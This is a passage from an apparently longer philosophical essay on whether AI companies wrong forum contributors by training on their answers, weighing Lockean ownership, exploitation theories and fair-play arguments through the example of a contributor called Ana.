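| A platform's contract claim | Breaking the site's terms of access | The platform | The platform's bargain with its visitors | Damages to the platform, or an order to stop |
| Ownership | Taking what someone made without permission | Each contributor | The product of their labour | A veto, or a share of the product |
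| Exploitation | Gaining unfairly from a weak bargaining position | Contributors who lack leverage | Fair terms | Better terms, for instance through joint bargaining |
| Fair share | Profiting from a shared resource and giving nothing back | Contributors as a group | The shared resource | Support for its upkeep |
| Consent | Using a gift beyond its terms | The giver | A say over what the gift is for | Asking first, and respecting a refusal |
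| Displacement | Drawing people away with a product built from the community's work | The community, including its readers | The community itself | Help to keep it going, or limits on the product |

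## The argument that contributors own what their labour made

The ownership claim relies on John Locke's argument about rights that people have before any state exists. The Supreme Court refused in *Feist* to treat effort as a source of copyright, but that does not settle the claim, because the Court was interpreting a statute and the Constitution. If Locke's argument works, Ana could own her answers even in a country with no copyright law, and a company that trained on them without asking could have stolen from her.

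### Locke's argument

Locke set out the argument in the *Second Treatise of Government*, published in 1689, to solve a problem about land and food. He believed that God had given the earth to everyone in common, which made it unclear how one person could rightly eat an apple from a wild tree. Everyone else had as much claim to the apple, and a person who waited for them all to agree would starve.

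His solution starts from the premise that people own themselves and so own their labour. Picking the apple joins the picker's labour to it, and nobody else can then take the apple without also taking something that belongs to the picker. The picker therefore owns the apple and needed no one's permission.

Locke added a condition, which philosophers call the proviso. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Locke, Meet Claude*, he says that labour creates an exclusive right at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Drinking from a river wrongs nobody because plenty of water remains, but someone who fences off the only spring in a desert leaves nothing as good for anyone else. The argument also assumes that people have a right to the materials they work on.

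### From stolen grain to stolen pictures

In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze examines what kind of theft artists could mean when they accuse image generators such as Midjourney of stealing. A 2023 open letter called the scraping of pictures the "greatest art heist in history". This is literally false, because a heist deprives the owner of a painting and these artists still have their work.

Plagiarism, or taking credit for someone else's work, comes closer to describing the general accusation against image generators. They occasionally produce near-copies, but too rarely to explain that accusation. A student can hand in a generated picture as homework, but the wrong is deceiving the teacher. Users can also imitate an artist's style. Many people added the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, to their prompts, until the developer Stability AI disabled the feature after he objected. But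 beginners also imitate artists they admire, and a user can generate a picture without imitating anyone in particular.

Goetze concludes that the artists are mainly complaining about theft of labour. This differs from Karl Marx's version, in which employers pay workers less than the value of what they make, because the artists never worked for the AI companies and own their own tools. A better guide is a digital artist's tweet about robots that fly into a farmer's field, harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. The bread is real bread, but the farmer gets nothing for the wheat. Combined with Locke, the argument runs as follows:

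1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour, including the work of their minds.
2. People own what they make by their own labour, if they had a right to use the materials.
3. Artists work with materials that anyone may use, such as ideas, techniques and pictures in the public domain.
4. So artists own their pictures.
5. Using what someone owns without their consent is a kind of theft, even if they still have it afterwards.
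6. AI developers used the artists' pictures to build models without their consent.
7. So the developers stole from the artists, and the work the developers did afterwards doesn't change that.

*Feist* doesn't refute this argument, because Goetze is describing the rights that artists ought to have. Goetze also says that if image generators involve theft, so do ChatGPT and other systems built on text collected without consent. That text would include Ana's answers.

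Some philosophers read Locke as saying that labour earns property because it is unpleasant and deserves compensation, which would weaken Ana's claim because she enjoys answering questions. This objection matters more for volunteers than for professionals. Goetze replies that the argument from self-ownership doesn't involve pain, that much creative work is tedious anyway, and that people who love physical work are still labouring. This seems right, since a farmer who enjoys farming owns the crop as much as one who hates it.

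### People learn from other people's work too

The main objection is that if any use of another person's work without consent is theft, almost every artist is a thief. A painter learns by studying thousands of pictures, many by living artists, without asking permission, and then sells new pictures that owe something to all of them. If the painter is innocent because learning from a picture takes nothing away from its owner, the AI developer seems to be innocent for the same reason.

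The comparison with human learning is now common in politics. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), President Trump used it in mid-2025 to dismiss the idea that companies should license everything they train on, saying that people don't pay anyone when they read. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress Legalize Learning* (2025) draws from it the general rule that the law should regulate what models produce and leave learning alone, whether a brain or a machine does the learning.

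Opponents reply that machines learn differently. The Copyright Alliance, a group that campaigns for rightsholders, makes this case in *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*. It quotes the US Copyright Office's point that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies and almost instant analysis. These differences are real, but they do little to support the ownership claim, because ownership doesn't usually depend on how well someone else remembers what they saw. If a student with a perfect memory read the whole forum in a week, nobody would say she had stolen Ana's answers.

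The comparison can also count against AI companies. The University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* argues that if learning excuses a company that copies without paying, it should excuse an ordinary person even more, since people memorise less text and can't write hundreds of novels a minute. This is a good reply to a company that downloaded pirated books, but it is less useful to Ana because anyone could already read her answers for free.

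Creators who want a right to refuse training need one that doesn't also restrict human learning. The blogger giovanh agrees that artists have a real complaint, but argues that if human learning needed a licence, art would become a "chain-of-custody system" that only large corporations could manage. A right that covers only machine training avoids that result, but its defenders have to explain why the same use of a picture is theft when a machine does it and not when a person does.

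### Whether the replies depend on labour

The first of Goetze's several explanations is about what artists expect when they share their work. They know that other artists will learn from it, and they generally welcome this, so nobody needs to ask. Until recently, most didn't know that anyone was collecting their pictures to train AI. No accepted norm covered that use, so developers needed explicit consent. Goetze compares the artists to people who post personal details on Facebook to keep up with friends, then find that the company uses those details to target advertising.

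The Facebook comparison shows that this reply depends little on labour. People can reasonably object to what a company does with their date of birth, even though they did no work to produce it. If the reply holds for dates of birth, it would also hold for Ana's answers, even if Locke was wrong and she didn't own them. The reply therefore supports the consent claim at least as well as the ownership claim.

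Goetze also points to scale. A human artist uses a few references at a time and works slowly, while an image generator may draw on billions of pictures and produces new ones very quickly. Goetze accepts that Locke's proviso doesn't strictly apply, because copying a picture leaves it there for everyone else, but argues that AI might still fail to leave enough and as good for other artists by "suffocating the competition". Goetze concedes that this unfairness would continue even if developers paid royalties. If a harm remains after the artists have agreed a price and received it, the harm isn't theft. A generator trained only on licensed pictures, or on the work of artists who died centuries ago, could put the same illustrators out of business.

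In a related reply, Goetze borrows the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Image generators take opportunities from artists, many of them badly paid, and enrich companies such as Google and Microsoft. That may well be unjust, but the injustice doesn't depend on whether the artists own their pictures, and other workers who lose their jobs to machines can make the same complaint.

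The reply that best reflects the artists' relationship with their work is about self-respect. Goetze argues that scraping on this scale, without trying to ask, treats artists as people whose wishes don't matter. The artist Karla Ortiz said of her pictures, "that's my life". But the effort she put in doesn't explain this attachment very well, because a five-minute sketch can mean more to an artist than a month of routine commissions.

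So labour has a smaller role in the argument than the word "theft" suggests. It gives a reason to think artists have some claim over their pictures, but it doesn't explain why a developer violates that claim and an art student doesn't. Someone who rejected Locke could accept all of the explanations Goetze gives for that difference.

### Copyright, galleries and responsibility

In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), Bozenhard describes the central problem as finding a right that restricts AI training without restricting human learning. The philosopher E. Shoemaker argued in *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024) that copyright should not provide such a right.

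Shoemaker imagines an artist, David Davidson, who discovers that Midjourney can imitate him. Davidson complains that he is losing commissions, that the company is profiting from a style he spent years developing, and that he can no longer control what pictures in that style show. Shoemaker takes the lost commissions seriously but thinks Davidson's complaint about them is the same as that of a weaver who lost work to the power loom. Copyright was never meant to protect weavers, Shoemaker argues, and artists don't deserve special protection from new technology.

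The complaint about free-riding would require something more like a patent. A copyright stops people from copying a work, whereas a patent stops them from making or using an invention at all. Patents are hard to get because they restrict other people so much. Only about 56% of US applications filed between 1996 and 2005 led to a patent, whereas anyone can get a copyright by writing down something original. If every picture came with patent-like protection, artists would need licences for their influences, and most would probably pay more than they received.

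Shoemaker considers the complaint about control through Immanuel Kant, who thought of a book as its author's speech, so that publishing it without permission makes the author speak against their will. Shoemaker replies that training doesn't communicate the artist's work to anyone. The picture the model generates usually doesn't either, since it is a new work in a similar style.

Shoemaker relies heavily on the idea that a model contains no copies. In one analogy, a visitor to the Louvre fills a notebook with the heights, materials and motifs of the sculptures, and sells it to a sculptor. The analogy is too generous to AI developers, who begin by copying the works and whose models sometimes memorise them. The law professor Bracha makes an argument in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that doesn't depend on the absence of copies, which is that a copy made strictly for training is irrelevant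 to copyright because no one will read it or look at it for its expression.

None of this refutes Locke, because Shoemaker considers copyright as an incentive and as protection for an author's speech, and doesn't test the idea that labour itself creates a right. But the patent argument also applies to that idea. A right strong enough to stop a company from learning from Ana's answers would also stop other programmers from learning from them, unless the right were limited to learning by machines.

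James McIntyre looks for such a limit in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). In one argument, according to Bozenhard's summary, McIntyre supposes that creators do have patent-like rights, but that people can still learn from the work because their freedom of thought outweighs those rights. An AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right to refuse. This would avoid the dilemma, but McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such strong rights. Another possible objection is that the relevant freedom belongs to the people who train the model. They could claim a freedom to study text with a computer, as a linguist does when counting how often a word occurs.

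McIntyre prefers a different argument. An art gallery can let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photography. Likewise, the owner of a website can let people read it while barring the programs that collect training data. The owner needs only a right to decide what equipment visitors may use, not a right to stop anyone from learning.

The gallery has this right because it controls the building. It can ban photographs of a painting whose artist died 400 years ago, and the living artists whose work it shows can't overrule it. So under McIntyre's argument, control belongs to the owner of the site, regardless of who did the work. McIntyre expects creators to negotiate protection with site owners. Bozenhard replies that only a few famous artists have that influence, because most artists depend on galleries and platforms to reach an audience. Meta trains AI on public Facebook and Instagram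 posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out.

The argument gives Ana even less. Her forum's owner could bar every AI company's crawler and then sell one of them her answers, much as Reddit sells access to its users' posts while suing Anthropic for scraping them. The right McIntyre defends would allow this. The forum's ban would also bind only companies that visit the site, just as a gallery's ban on cameras binds only people who enter. If the forum has already released its archive as a public download, a company can train on that instead.

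Bozenhard proposes "inspirational responsibility" as a different basis for restricting training. People are responsible for how they use other people's work. Readers blame plagiarists, praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and can ask any writer to justify a borrowing. Bozenhard argues that an AI system can't be responsible in this way because it is not a person. Creative communities rely on this responsibility to maintain trust and proper credit, so they have a reason to restrict machine learning but not human learning.

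This matters on a forum. If a programmer posts Ana's fix as his own, other members can criticise him, and he can apologise or defend himself. If a chatbot gives a customer the same fix, Ana will probably never know, and she has nobody in the conversation to confront. But the managers who chose the training data are people who can explain their choice and take the blame for it. Bozenhard anticipates this objection and replies that responsibility might then be spread too widely, which isn't very convincing, since hundreds of people share responsibility for a newspaper and readers still know whom to complain to. He also leaves open what property right would follow from his idea, which seems to support a duty to give credit more directly than a right to refuse training.

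### Why mixing labour with something would make it yours

Goetze sets aside a more basic doubt, which Robert Nozick, a strong defender of private property, raised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asked whether someone who pours their can of tomato juice into the sea, so that it spreads evenly through the water, now owns the sea or has just wasted the juice. Someone who mixes what they own with what they don't own might lose what they had instead of gaining the rest.

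Nozick considered the reply that people are entitled to the value their labour adds, but that would explain only why someone should own the improvement, not the whole object. Other critics object to the idea of mixing labour with an object. *Some General Remarks on Private Property* (2026) calls Locke's reasoning circular, because labour must already be property before it can turn anything else into property. It also cites Jeremy Waldron's 1983 argument that the idea of mixing is confused, and adds that nobody can measure how much labour has gone in. This is a practical problem on a forum, where it is hard to say whether someone who corrects a typo in Ana's answer becomes a part-owner of it.

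The tomato juice example is most damaging to Kreuder's claim that contributors own part of what a model produces. Ana's 400 answers are a tiny part of the training data, so her labour seems far too diluted to give her a share of the result. But someone who steals a can of juice and pours it into the sea has still stolen the juice. Ana can therefore give up any claim to the model and still object to how the company got its material.

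Locke's argument also gives too many people a claim to the same output. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) considers whether the labour that counts when a model generates something should be that of the user, the engineers or the countless people whose work went into the training data. It concludes that a right based on labour should cover only what each person actually made. The Cato Institute article uses Locke to support property rights in personalised AI tools, arguing that these tools will increasingly be products of their users' own labour.

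These claims could be ranked by value. Williams argues that training materials account for most of a model's value and that the work done inside AI companies is incidental. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the contributors own the model. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) describes inferring a property right from the creation of value as a fallacy. A good teacher, for example, may account for much of a pupil's later success but doesn't own any of the pupil's salary.

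Ownership is also less necessary when copying leaves the original in place. Locke wanted to know who could eat the apple, because two people can't both eat it. But Ana and a thousand other people can all use her answer at once. Goetze replies that theft doesn't always deprive its victim of anything, and that it is wrong because using someone's property without consent disrespects them. It's true that secretly reading someone's diary wrongs them even if you put it back. But a diary is private, and Ana published her answers so that strangers would use them.

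### How much of an answer Ana owns

Even if Nozick's doubt has an answer, Locke's argument applies to some parts of Ana's work much better than others. Her post about the database tool that loses data, for example, contains a clear explanation, the cause of the fault and a ten-line fix.

She has a fairly good claim to the explanation because she chose the words. Other people can explain the same fault in many other ways, so her owning this version still leaves enough and as good for them.

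The cause of the fault is different because Ana discovered it but didn't make it. If the fault has only one cause, there is no other for anyone else to find. If she owned it, other programmers couldn't repair their own databases without her permission. Nozick raised a similar problem about patents, which can exclude people who would have invented the same thing by themselves. He thought independent inventors should keep the right to use what they invent, and patents should expire. Many people use this database tool, and one of them might have found the cause a week after Ana.

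The fix falls somewhere in between. Ana can own her version without restricting anyone else if there are hundreds of reasonable ways to write the code, but if there are only two or three, owning the code comes close to owning the method. Locke's proviso therefore gives roughly the same result as copyright law, and Ana gets no control over the part of her answer that a chatbot's customers mostly want.

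Ana also had help with her answer. Someone described the fault in enough detail for her to investigate it, a commenter noticed a mistake in her first version, and she had learned the debugging technique from an answer a stranger posted years earlier. She never asked the stranger's permission to learn from it. If learning from someone's work requires consent, her right to her own materials is in doubt, and so is her ownership of the answer. If it doesn't, the AI company can use the same defence. She could point out that she gave something back to the forum and the company didn't. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it is about reciprocity, and it would be just as good if nobody owned the answers.

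Moderators have an even weaker ownership claim. A moderator who deletes spam every evening for five years helps produce a forum that people want to read, but no separate product to own. Locke's argument could at most give moderators an undivided share in the whole forum, along with everyone who ever posted there.

The ownership claim is most convincing when a company takes text that someone never released, like the private drafts on Ana's unsecured server. It also has some force when a model reproduces a long and distinctive explanation almost word for word. Even if Ana owns the wording of her published answers, she let other people use it when she posted them under a share-alike licence. Whether the company wronged her by copying it therefore depends on what she agreed to and whether the company kept to those terms.

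## The argument from exploitation and fair shares

Ana could still argue that the company exploited her, or that it owes the forum a fair share, even if nobody can own a forum answer and the company kept to every term of her licence. Both claims are easier to defend if answering questions counts as work, which isn't obvious when she does it in the evenings because she likes it.

### Whether a forum answer is labour

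In 2024 the philosopher Julian Jonker proposed two ways to decide whether producing data is labour. One relies on the everyday idea of work as something that takes priority over other activities. Jonker imagines Joti, an investment analyst who is practising a manoeuvre in *Call of Duty* to relax when her spouse calls her to dinner. If she says she is busy, her spouse can reply that she isn't, because she is only playing a video game. Johan, an esports professional, is practising the same manoeuvre. His spouse can complain that he works at dinner time, but can't sensibly tell him that he isn't busy.

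People also expect work to take effort and to deserve pay or thanks. Most data contributions don't meet these expectations. A professor who types a query into a search engine gives the search company useful data, but few people would say she is working for it. Jonker thinks this explains why the idea of data as labour sounds odd, but doesn't think it settles the matter, since the everyday idea of work also left out housework and childcare for a long time.

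Ana does better than the professor. She spent a weekend tracing a fault in a database tool, which took skill. Still, if her family calls her to dinner while she is typing an answer, they can fairly say that the stranger can wait. A moderator removing abuse while trolls flood the forum has a better excuse for being late.

Jonker's other test, drawn from political economy, is whether contributors have the weakness that labour law exists to correct. Most people need a steady income and so have to sell their labour. An employer can usually manage without one worker more easily than the worker can manage without a wage. Employment contracts also leave a lot open, so an employer can keep making new demands. Jonker finds the same pattern online. Nearly everyone who uses the internet hands over data, a large platform would lose very little if one user left, and platforms reserve the right to reuse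 the data for purposes nobody has thought of yet. On this test, the law should treat data as labour and help contributors to bargain together.

Some economists would rather treat contributors as investors. Jonker replies that investors and contributors have different problems. Disclosure rules help shareholders because they know less than their company's managers, but users can't change a platform's terms even when they understand every word. European rules on tracking notices, for example, have mostly annoyed people, who go on accepting the tracking.

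Ana has the bargaining weakness that Jonker describes, but unlike a worker, she could stop answering questions tomorrow and still pay her rent. Jonker is also writing mainly about platforms and their users, who have an agreement. A worker can turn down a bad offer, but the company that scraped the forum never made Ana one. Even if her answers are labour in Jonker's second sense, it doesn't follow that anyone owes her back pay. The test supports giving contributors more power over future terms.

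### Answers and clicks

Li and colleagues compare kinds of data labour along six dimensions, which the table applies to Ana's answers and a search engine user's clicks.

| Dimension | Ana's answers | Clicks on search results |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility: does she know that someone is recording her activity? | Yes, she posts the answers herself | Often not |
| End-use awareness: does she know how the data makes money? | Not when she wrote the older answers | Partly, if she notices personalised adverts |
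| Collaboration: does she produce it with other people? | Yes, others ask, comment and correct | No |
| Openness: can outsiders get the data? | Yes, anyone can copy it | No, the search company guards it |
| Replaceability: could someone else have supplied it? | Sometimes only a few people could | Almost anyone could |
| Livelihood overlap: is it part of how she earns a living? | Slightly, if she is a programmer | No |

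Ana's answers look much more like work than clicks do, because she produces them knowingly and with other people, and some need uncommon skill. But this doesn't always give her more power. Li and colleagues distinguish "power-to", control over one's own contributions, from "power-over", the ability to make a company change its behaviour. Ana has very little power-to because old copies of the forum's archive stay in circulation. A user whose clicks sit in one company's private logs may have more, at least where privacy law requires the company to delete them on request.

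Collaboration can both strengthen and weaken a contributor's power. Reddit's moderators knew one another and could negotiate together for better moderation tools, which would be much harder for millions of strangers clicking on links. But someone who leaves a community in protest also loses friends. Li and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia editor who doesn't want companies to exploit their work but stays because of the people there.

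### Few buyers and no wage

In the short paper *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), including Lanier and Weyl, make an economic case for paying contributors. They object that companies treat data as capital created by watching willing users. They argue that this ignores users' part in producing the data, gives people too little reason to produce more, and distributes the gains unequally. They also argue that it feeds fears of automation, because people see machines replacing them but don't see their own contribution to the machines.

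On this account, companies persist with the practice because a few dominant buyers benefit from it. In a market with a single buyer, which economists call a monopsony, that buyer might pay nothing. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 hours of useful answers a year for free and could attract another 100 hours by paying $20 an hour. Paying for only the extra hours would cost $2,000. But the existing contributors would probably want the same rate, raising the total to $22,000, or $220 for each extra hour. Unless the new answers are worth that much to the platform, it does better to pay nobody. The public then misses out on answers worth more than they would have cost to write. A platform with serious rivals might have to pay anyway, because its contributors could go elsewhere.

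This describes a platform that solicits data better than it describes a company that scrapes an existing archive. Any number of AI companies can copy Ana's forum for free, so she would get nothing for her old answers even if a hundred buyers competed for them.

The claim about under-supply is also only partly right. Ana wrote 400 answers without a wage, and volunteers built Wikipedia without one. Still, AI companies spend more and more on making their own training data, as Williams points out, so they must want material that volunteers don't supply. That is a reason to pay for new work, but it doesn't show that the company treated Ana unfairly over work she had already finished.

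### What makes something exploitation

Philosophers apply the word "exploitation" to more than factory work. Ferguson and Veneziani (2018), in *Exploitation*, mention surrogate motherhood, drug trials and the price of life-saving medicines. Vrousalis (2018), in a survey of the theories also titled *Exploitation*, starts from an outline that nearly everyone accepts: one person exploits another by taking advantage of them to benefit from their social relationship. The theories disagree about what taking advantage means. It must mean more than using someone's weakness, since a chess player does that to an opponent without wronging anyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes.

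Exploitation is also different from robbery. A mugger who takes a purse gains at the victim's expense, but Vrousalis denies that this alone makes the mugger an exploiter. So the "labour theft" that *AI Art is Theft* alleges would be a separate wrong, and proving it would not prove exploitation. Three well-known theories of exploitation give different results for Ana.

Karl Marx thought that wages hide unpaid work, which he called surplus labour. Suppose a worker's daily wage buys goods that take six hours to make, but the contract requires twelve hours of work. The worker spends half the day earning the wage and the other half working for the employer for nothing. Marx measured the rate of exploitation by dividing unpaid labour by paid labour, which gives 100% here. Workers accept these terms because they don't own factories or land and would otherwise starve.

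Marx's ratio does not apply to Ana, although her case may look worse because all her hours were unpaid. If each answer took half an hour, she gave 200 hours and got no wage, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. She was never in the relationship it measures, because she sold her time to nobody and no lack of property forced her to write. Marx also relied on the theory that labour is the source of all value, which most economists have abandoned. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to rescue the charge by arguing that workers at least make the products that have value, and that capitalists take part of that value. His argument would also cover a forum answer, but Ana was still not compelled to write hers.

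Without the compulsion, the account would class too much as exploitation. Vrousalis points out that every gift is an unequal exchange of labour, yet giving presents is not generally exploitative. He allows that a giver can be exploited. In his example, Charlotte gives away everything she has to impress Werther, who doesn't love her but enjoys the attention and keeps the presents. Ana differs from Charlotte because she gave other programmers what she could easily spare. A moderator is much closer to Charlotte if he wears himself out for years because he can't bear to see the forum fail, while its owner sells the archive.

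**Wertheimer on unfair transactions.** Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and both gain. In his view, it depends on whether the price is fair, and a fair price is roughly what a competitive market would produce. John Locke similarly wrote in a tract on prices that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. But he saw nothing wrong with selling corn for more in a hungry town than in a well-fed one, if that was the going rate there.

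Ana made no deal with the AI company, so there is no price to judge. Bargaining in a competitive market would probably not have helped her much. Each company would offer her about what her answers add to the value of its model, which is close to nothing, and many other programmers answer questions for free. On this account, a company that pays her nothing pays almost exactly the fair price.

Many people will see that result as a sign that the test is flawed. A coding assistant trained without any programming forums would be much worse, so a company might pay a great deal for all the answers together, even though it would pay almost nothing for any one person's. Contributors who sold as a group could ask for part of the larger sum. Wertheimer's theory doesn't settle whether to judge the fairness of the company's terms against the price for one person's answers or the price for everyone's,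 and whether Ana counts as exploited depends almost entirely on that choice.

In his survey, Vrousalis describes theories that treat exploitation as an injury to freedom. He defends one of them in his book *Exploitation as Domination*, the subject of Jacobin's *Only Socialism Can Put an End to Exploitation* (2023). On this view, an exploiter has power over other people and uses it to enrich himself from their work. If one person owns the only well, everyone else who needs water is in that person's power, even if the owner never threatens anyone.

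Vrousalis uses a numerical example to show that exploitation need not leave its victim worse off. Two people live off common land and get 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, who now does all the work and gets 6 units while the owner gets 100. The worker has agreed to this and is better off than before. The arrangement still looks exploitative, especially since an equal split would have given each of them 53.

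The domination account is the most promising of the three for unpaid contributors, but it fits platforms better than AI companies. A site that controls the only place where specialists can meet has power over them, and so does a social network that artists need in order to reach buyers. The AI company that scraped Ana's forum had no such power when she wrote her answers, because she needed nothing from it. But if the forum closes and Ana can do her job only with the company's assistant, she will depend on the company, and it can then charge her for access to knowledge that she and her friends used to share freely. In that case, the exploitation would begin when she became dependent, some years after the scraping.

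All three tests require a relationship between Ana and the company, and there was hardly any. An objector might therefore say that the whole arrangement is exploitative, even if no single transaction in it is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on how the AI industry evaluates its models, describes such exploitation as a pattern that turns some people's effort and risks into other people's benefits, under rules that the first group can hardly contest. This fits the web quite well, because contributors didn't choose the rule that public text is free to train on and can do little to change it. But the pattern alone can't be enough to show exploitation, because it also fits the parents of the company's engineers, who weren't paid for raising them. The complaint has to be about who sets the rules, so it supports giving contributors a say more directly than it supports paying them.

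### Whether unpaid work online is exploited too easily

David Hesmondhalgh, who studies the media industries, criticised this line of thought in a 2010 article, *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries*. He thought people writing about the internet moved too quickly from "unpaid" to "exploited", and doubted that people who comment on television shows online are exploited in the way that sweatshop workers are. Most cultural work throughout history has been unpaid. The music and football industries would have nobody to hire if huge numbers of young people didn't practise instruments or play football every day, but it would be strange to conclude that those industries exploit a child playing football in a park.

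Hesmondhalgh also asked what political demand the charge of exploitation supports. If all unpaid activity that helps a business is exploitation, the remedy would seem to be wages for all of it, which few people want. He was more worried about unpaid interns, who do the same tasks as paid staff and often can't get into the industry any other way.

His criticism fits Ana well. She enjoys the work, as many contributors to shared projects do, and Williams describes their work as fulfilling in a way that is rare in the rest of the economy. People can be exploited in work they enjoy, as when an employer underpays a nurse who loves nursing. But the nurse needs a wage, while Ana got what she wanted from the forum.

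The football comparison is weaker in one respect. The football industry hires a few of the children and leaves the park as it was, whereas a coding assistant can do what Ana did on the forum, for the same people. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes the related point that worries about taking value from unpaid people are not new, but that a model's imitation of their work makes the connection to them easier to see. This visibility doesn't make the taking more unjust, though it may explain why people who tolerated advertising on their posts for twenty years object to training.

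The exploitation claim is fairly weak against a company that only scraped public pages. It is stronger against platforms whose users would lose too much by leaving, and for moderators who keep working out of loyalty long after they have stopped enjoying the work.

### Why free data might not be fair

The fair-share claim doesn't require a relationship with Ana in particular. *Big Data Justice* (Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues, 2021) gave an early philosophical version of it. The paper raised two objections to the view that public data should be free for anyone to use because it is plentiful and using it doesn't spoil it. One objection was about inequality, and the other was about what contributors could have expected.

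The objection about inequality is that free use makes some people much richer than others in a way that society has reason to prevent. Ana and the AI company have the same right to download the forum's archive. Ana can only read it, but the company has the computers to turn it into a product, and it keeps the profits.

This argument is serious, but it has little to do with labour. It would apply equally to satellite pictures or weather records that no volunteer had worked on, if only a few rich companies could profit from them. It gives the public a claim on the company, and Ana shares in that claim as a citizen whether she wrote 400 answers or none. *AI automation is enclosure* reaches a similar result with a "data rent" modelled on Thomas Paine's 1797 argument that landowners owe the community a ground rent, since nobody made the land and it once belonged to everyone. That reasoning works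 for land, but people made the forum, so a rent that goes equally to everyone ignores those with the most obvious claim.

The other objection, from Spiekermann and colleagues, is that contributors did not and could not anticipate that their work would be used to train AI. If they had known, they might have asked for something in return or spent their time on something else. But an unexpected use is not always unfair. Climate scientists reconstruct past weather from the logbooks of nineteenth-century ships, whose officers could not have anticipated this use, and nobody thinks the scientists owe the officers' descendants anything. The objection also seems to require that contributors would have had reasonable grounds to refuse.

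Spiekermann and colleagues conclude that charging for extensive use of public data is *pro tanto* permissible and desirable, meaning there is a real reason to charge but other reasons could outweigh it. Because the conclusion is limited to extensive use, it applies to a company that takes the whole archive but not to a student who downloads a few pages.

### Fair play and Nozick's loudspeakers

A debt to the forum's makers in particular would need a principle that people who benefit from a group's efforts owe that group something. H. L. A. Hart proposed one in 1955. He argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict what each may do, those who have kept the rules have a right that others who benefit keep them too. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play. If everyone in a village takes a turn clearing the ditches, a farmer whose fields stay dry should not skip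 his turn just because the others will do it anyway.

Robert Nozick replied with an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Your neighbours set up a public address system and assign you and the 364 other adults one day each to run it by playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening. Nozick thought you would not have to give up your day when it came, because you never asked for the broadcasts and might prefer to have the day to yourself. He argued that people can't put you in debt by giving you something and then demanding payment, just as a stranger can't throw a book into your house and bill you for it.

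The reply is convincing about the neighbour, who would have to leave home to avoid the benefit, but much less so about the AI company. The company found the forum, sent a program to copy the text, including Ana's answers, and built a product with it. It could have left the forum alone, and its model would have been only slightly worse.

A. John Simmons described a closer case in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). A man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then goes to it at night and takes water they will never miss. Simmons thought this man does owe his share, because he went out of his way to take the benefit, knowing how others had produced it. The case is useful for the fair-share claim because the neighbours lose nothing but can still complain that he took the benefit of their work without doing any of it.

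Unlike the well-diggers, a forum doesn't expect everyone who benefits to take a turn. Most visitors read an answer and leave, and the members are glad to have helped. A freelance programmer may earn a good living for ten years with the forum's help and never answer a question. Few people would say she owes the forum part of her income. If she owes nothing, the company can say that it has only done the same thing on a larger scale.

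Defenders of the fair-share claim can answer this in two ways. They can appeal to the rules the members accepted, which on Ana's forum include giving credit and sharing adaptations on the same terms. Fair play would then require the company to do the same, so it would owe openness and acknowledgement more clearly than money. Or they can appeal to scale. The forum can easily support a million readers who each take a little, partly because some will come back to answer questions, but it may not survive a company that takes everything and then answers the readers' questions itself. Internet Policy Review's *Mining the commons* combines both points, arguing that mass scraping of Wikipedia breaks the bargain behind a shared resource even where it is legal, because "open inputs justify closed outputs".

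The appeal to scale seems stronger to me than the appeal to the rules, but it makes the debt depend on whether the forum is harmed. The principle also fits moderators better than Ana, because they gave up evenings to do a chore the forum needed, much as Nozick's neighbours gave up their days, while Ana mostly did what she felt like.

### Most benefits create no debt

The legal objection about incidental benefits has a moral version. If every benefit created a debt, nobody could repay all their debts, because everyone relies on other people's unpaid contributions. Software companies use mathematics that nobody charges for, and restaurants cook dishes that other people invented. Even inventors with patents collect very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations,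 with nearly all the rest going to consumers.

This defeats any version of the fair-share claim in which profiting from other people's work is enough to create a debt. A narrower version survives, in which a company owes a debt when it relies heavily on a resource that particular people still have to maintain. Unlike the theorems of dead mathematicians, a forum needs moderators, servers and people willing to answer next year's questions, so a company that depends on it has a reason to help with the costs. That reason is weaker for an archive that the company has already copied and no longer needs anyone to update.

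### Whether cheap AI already repays contributors

The company might accept that it owes something but reply that it has already given enough in return. Ana can ask its chatbot about her own programming problems, often for free, and get an answer in seconds, which may have saved her more hours than she spent on the forum. Williams considers a version of this reply that compares AI companies to fertiliser companies, because they sell something that makes everyone else's fields more productive. The benefits it cites include a "staggering array" of new results in mathematics. Williams rejects the comparison because scholars mostly don't work for profit, while the companies that sell to them hope to make fortunes.

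That is not a very good reason, since a farmer who grows food for his family can still get a fair deal from a fertiliser company that wants to get rich. A better test is how the gains are divided. In Vrousalis's example of the enclosed land, the worker benefits from the arrangement, but it is still unfair because the owner takes nearly all the surplus. The reply is strong if AI companies compete hard and charge little, because most of the gain then goes to their users, but weak if a few companies end up able to charge what they like.

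Nozick's argument also counts against the company. If giving people benefits they didn't ask for can't create a debt, it can't settle one either, and Ana never agreed to take a chatbot in exchange for her answers. She does use the chatbot willingly, but the company also used her answers willingly, so it can't treat her use as acceptance of a benefit without treating its own the same way.

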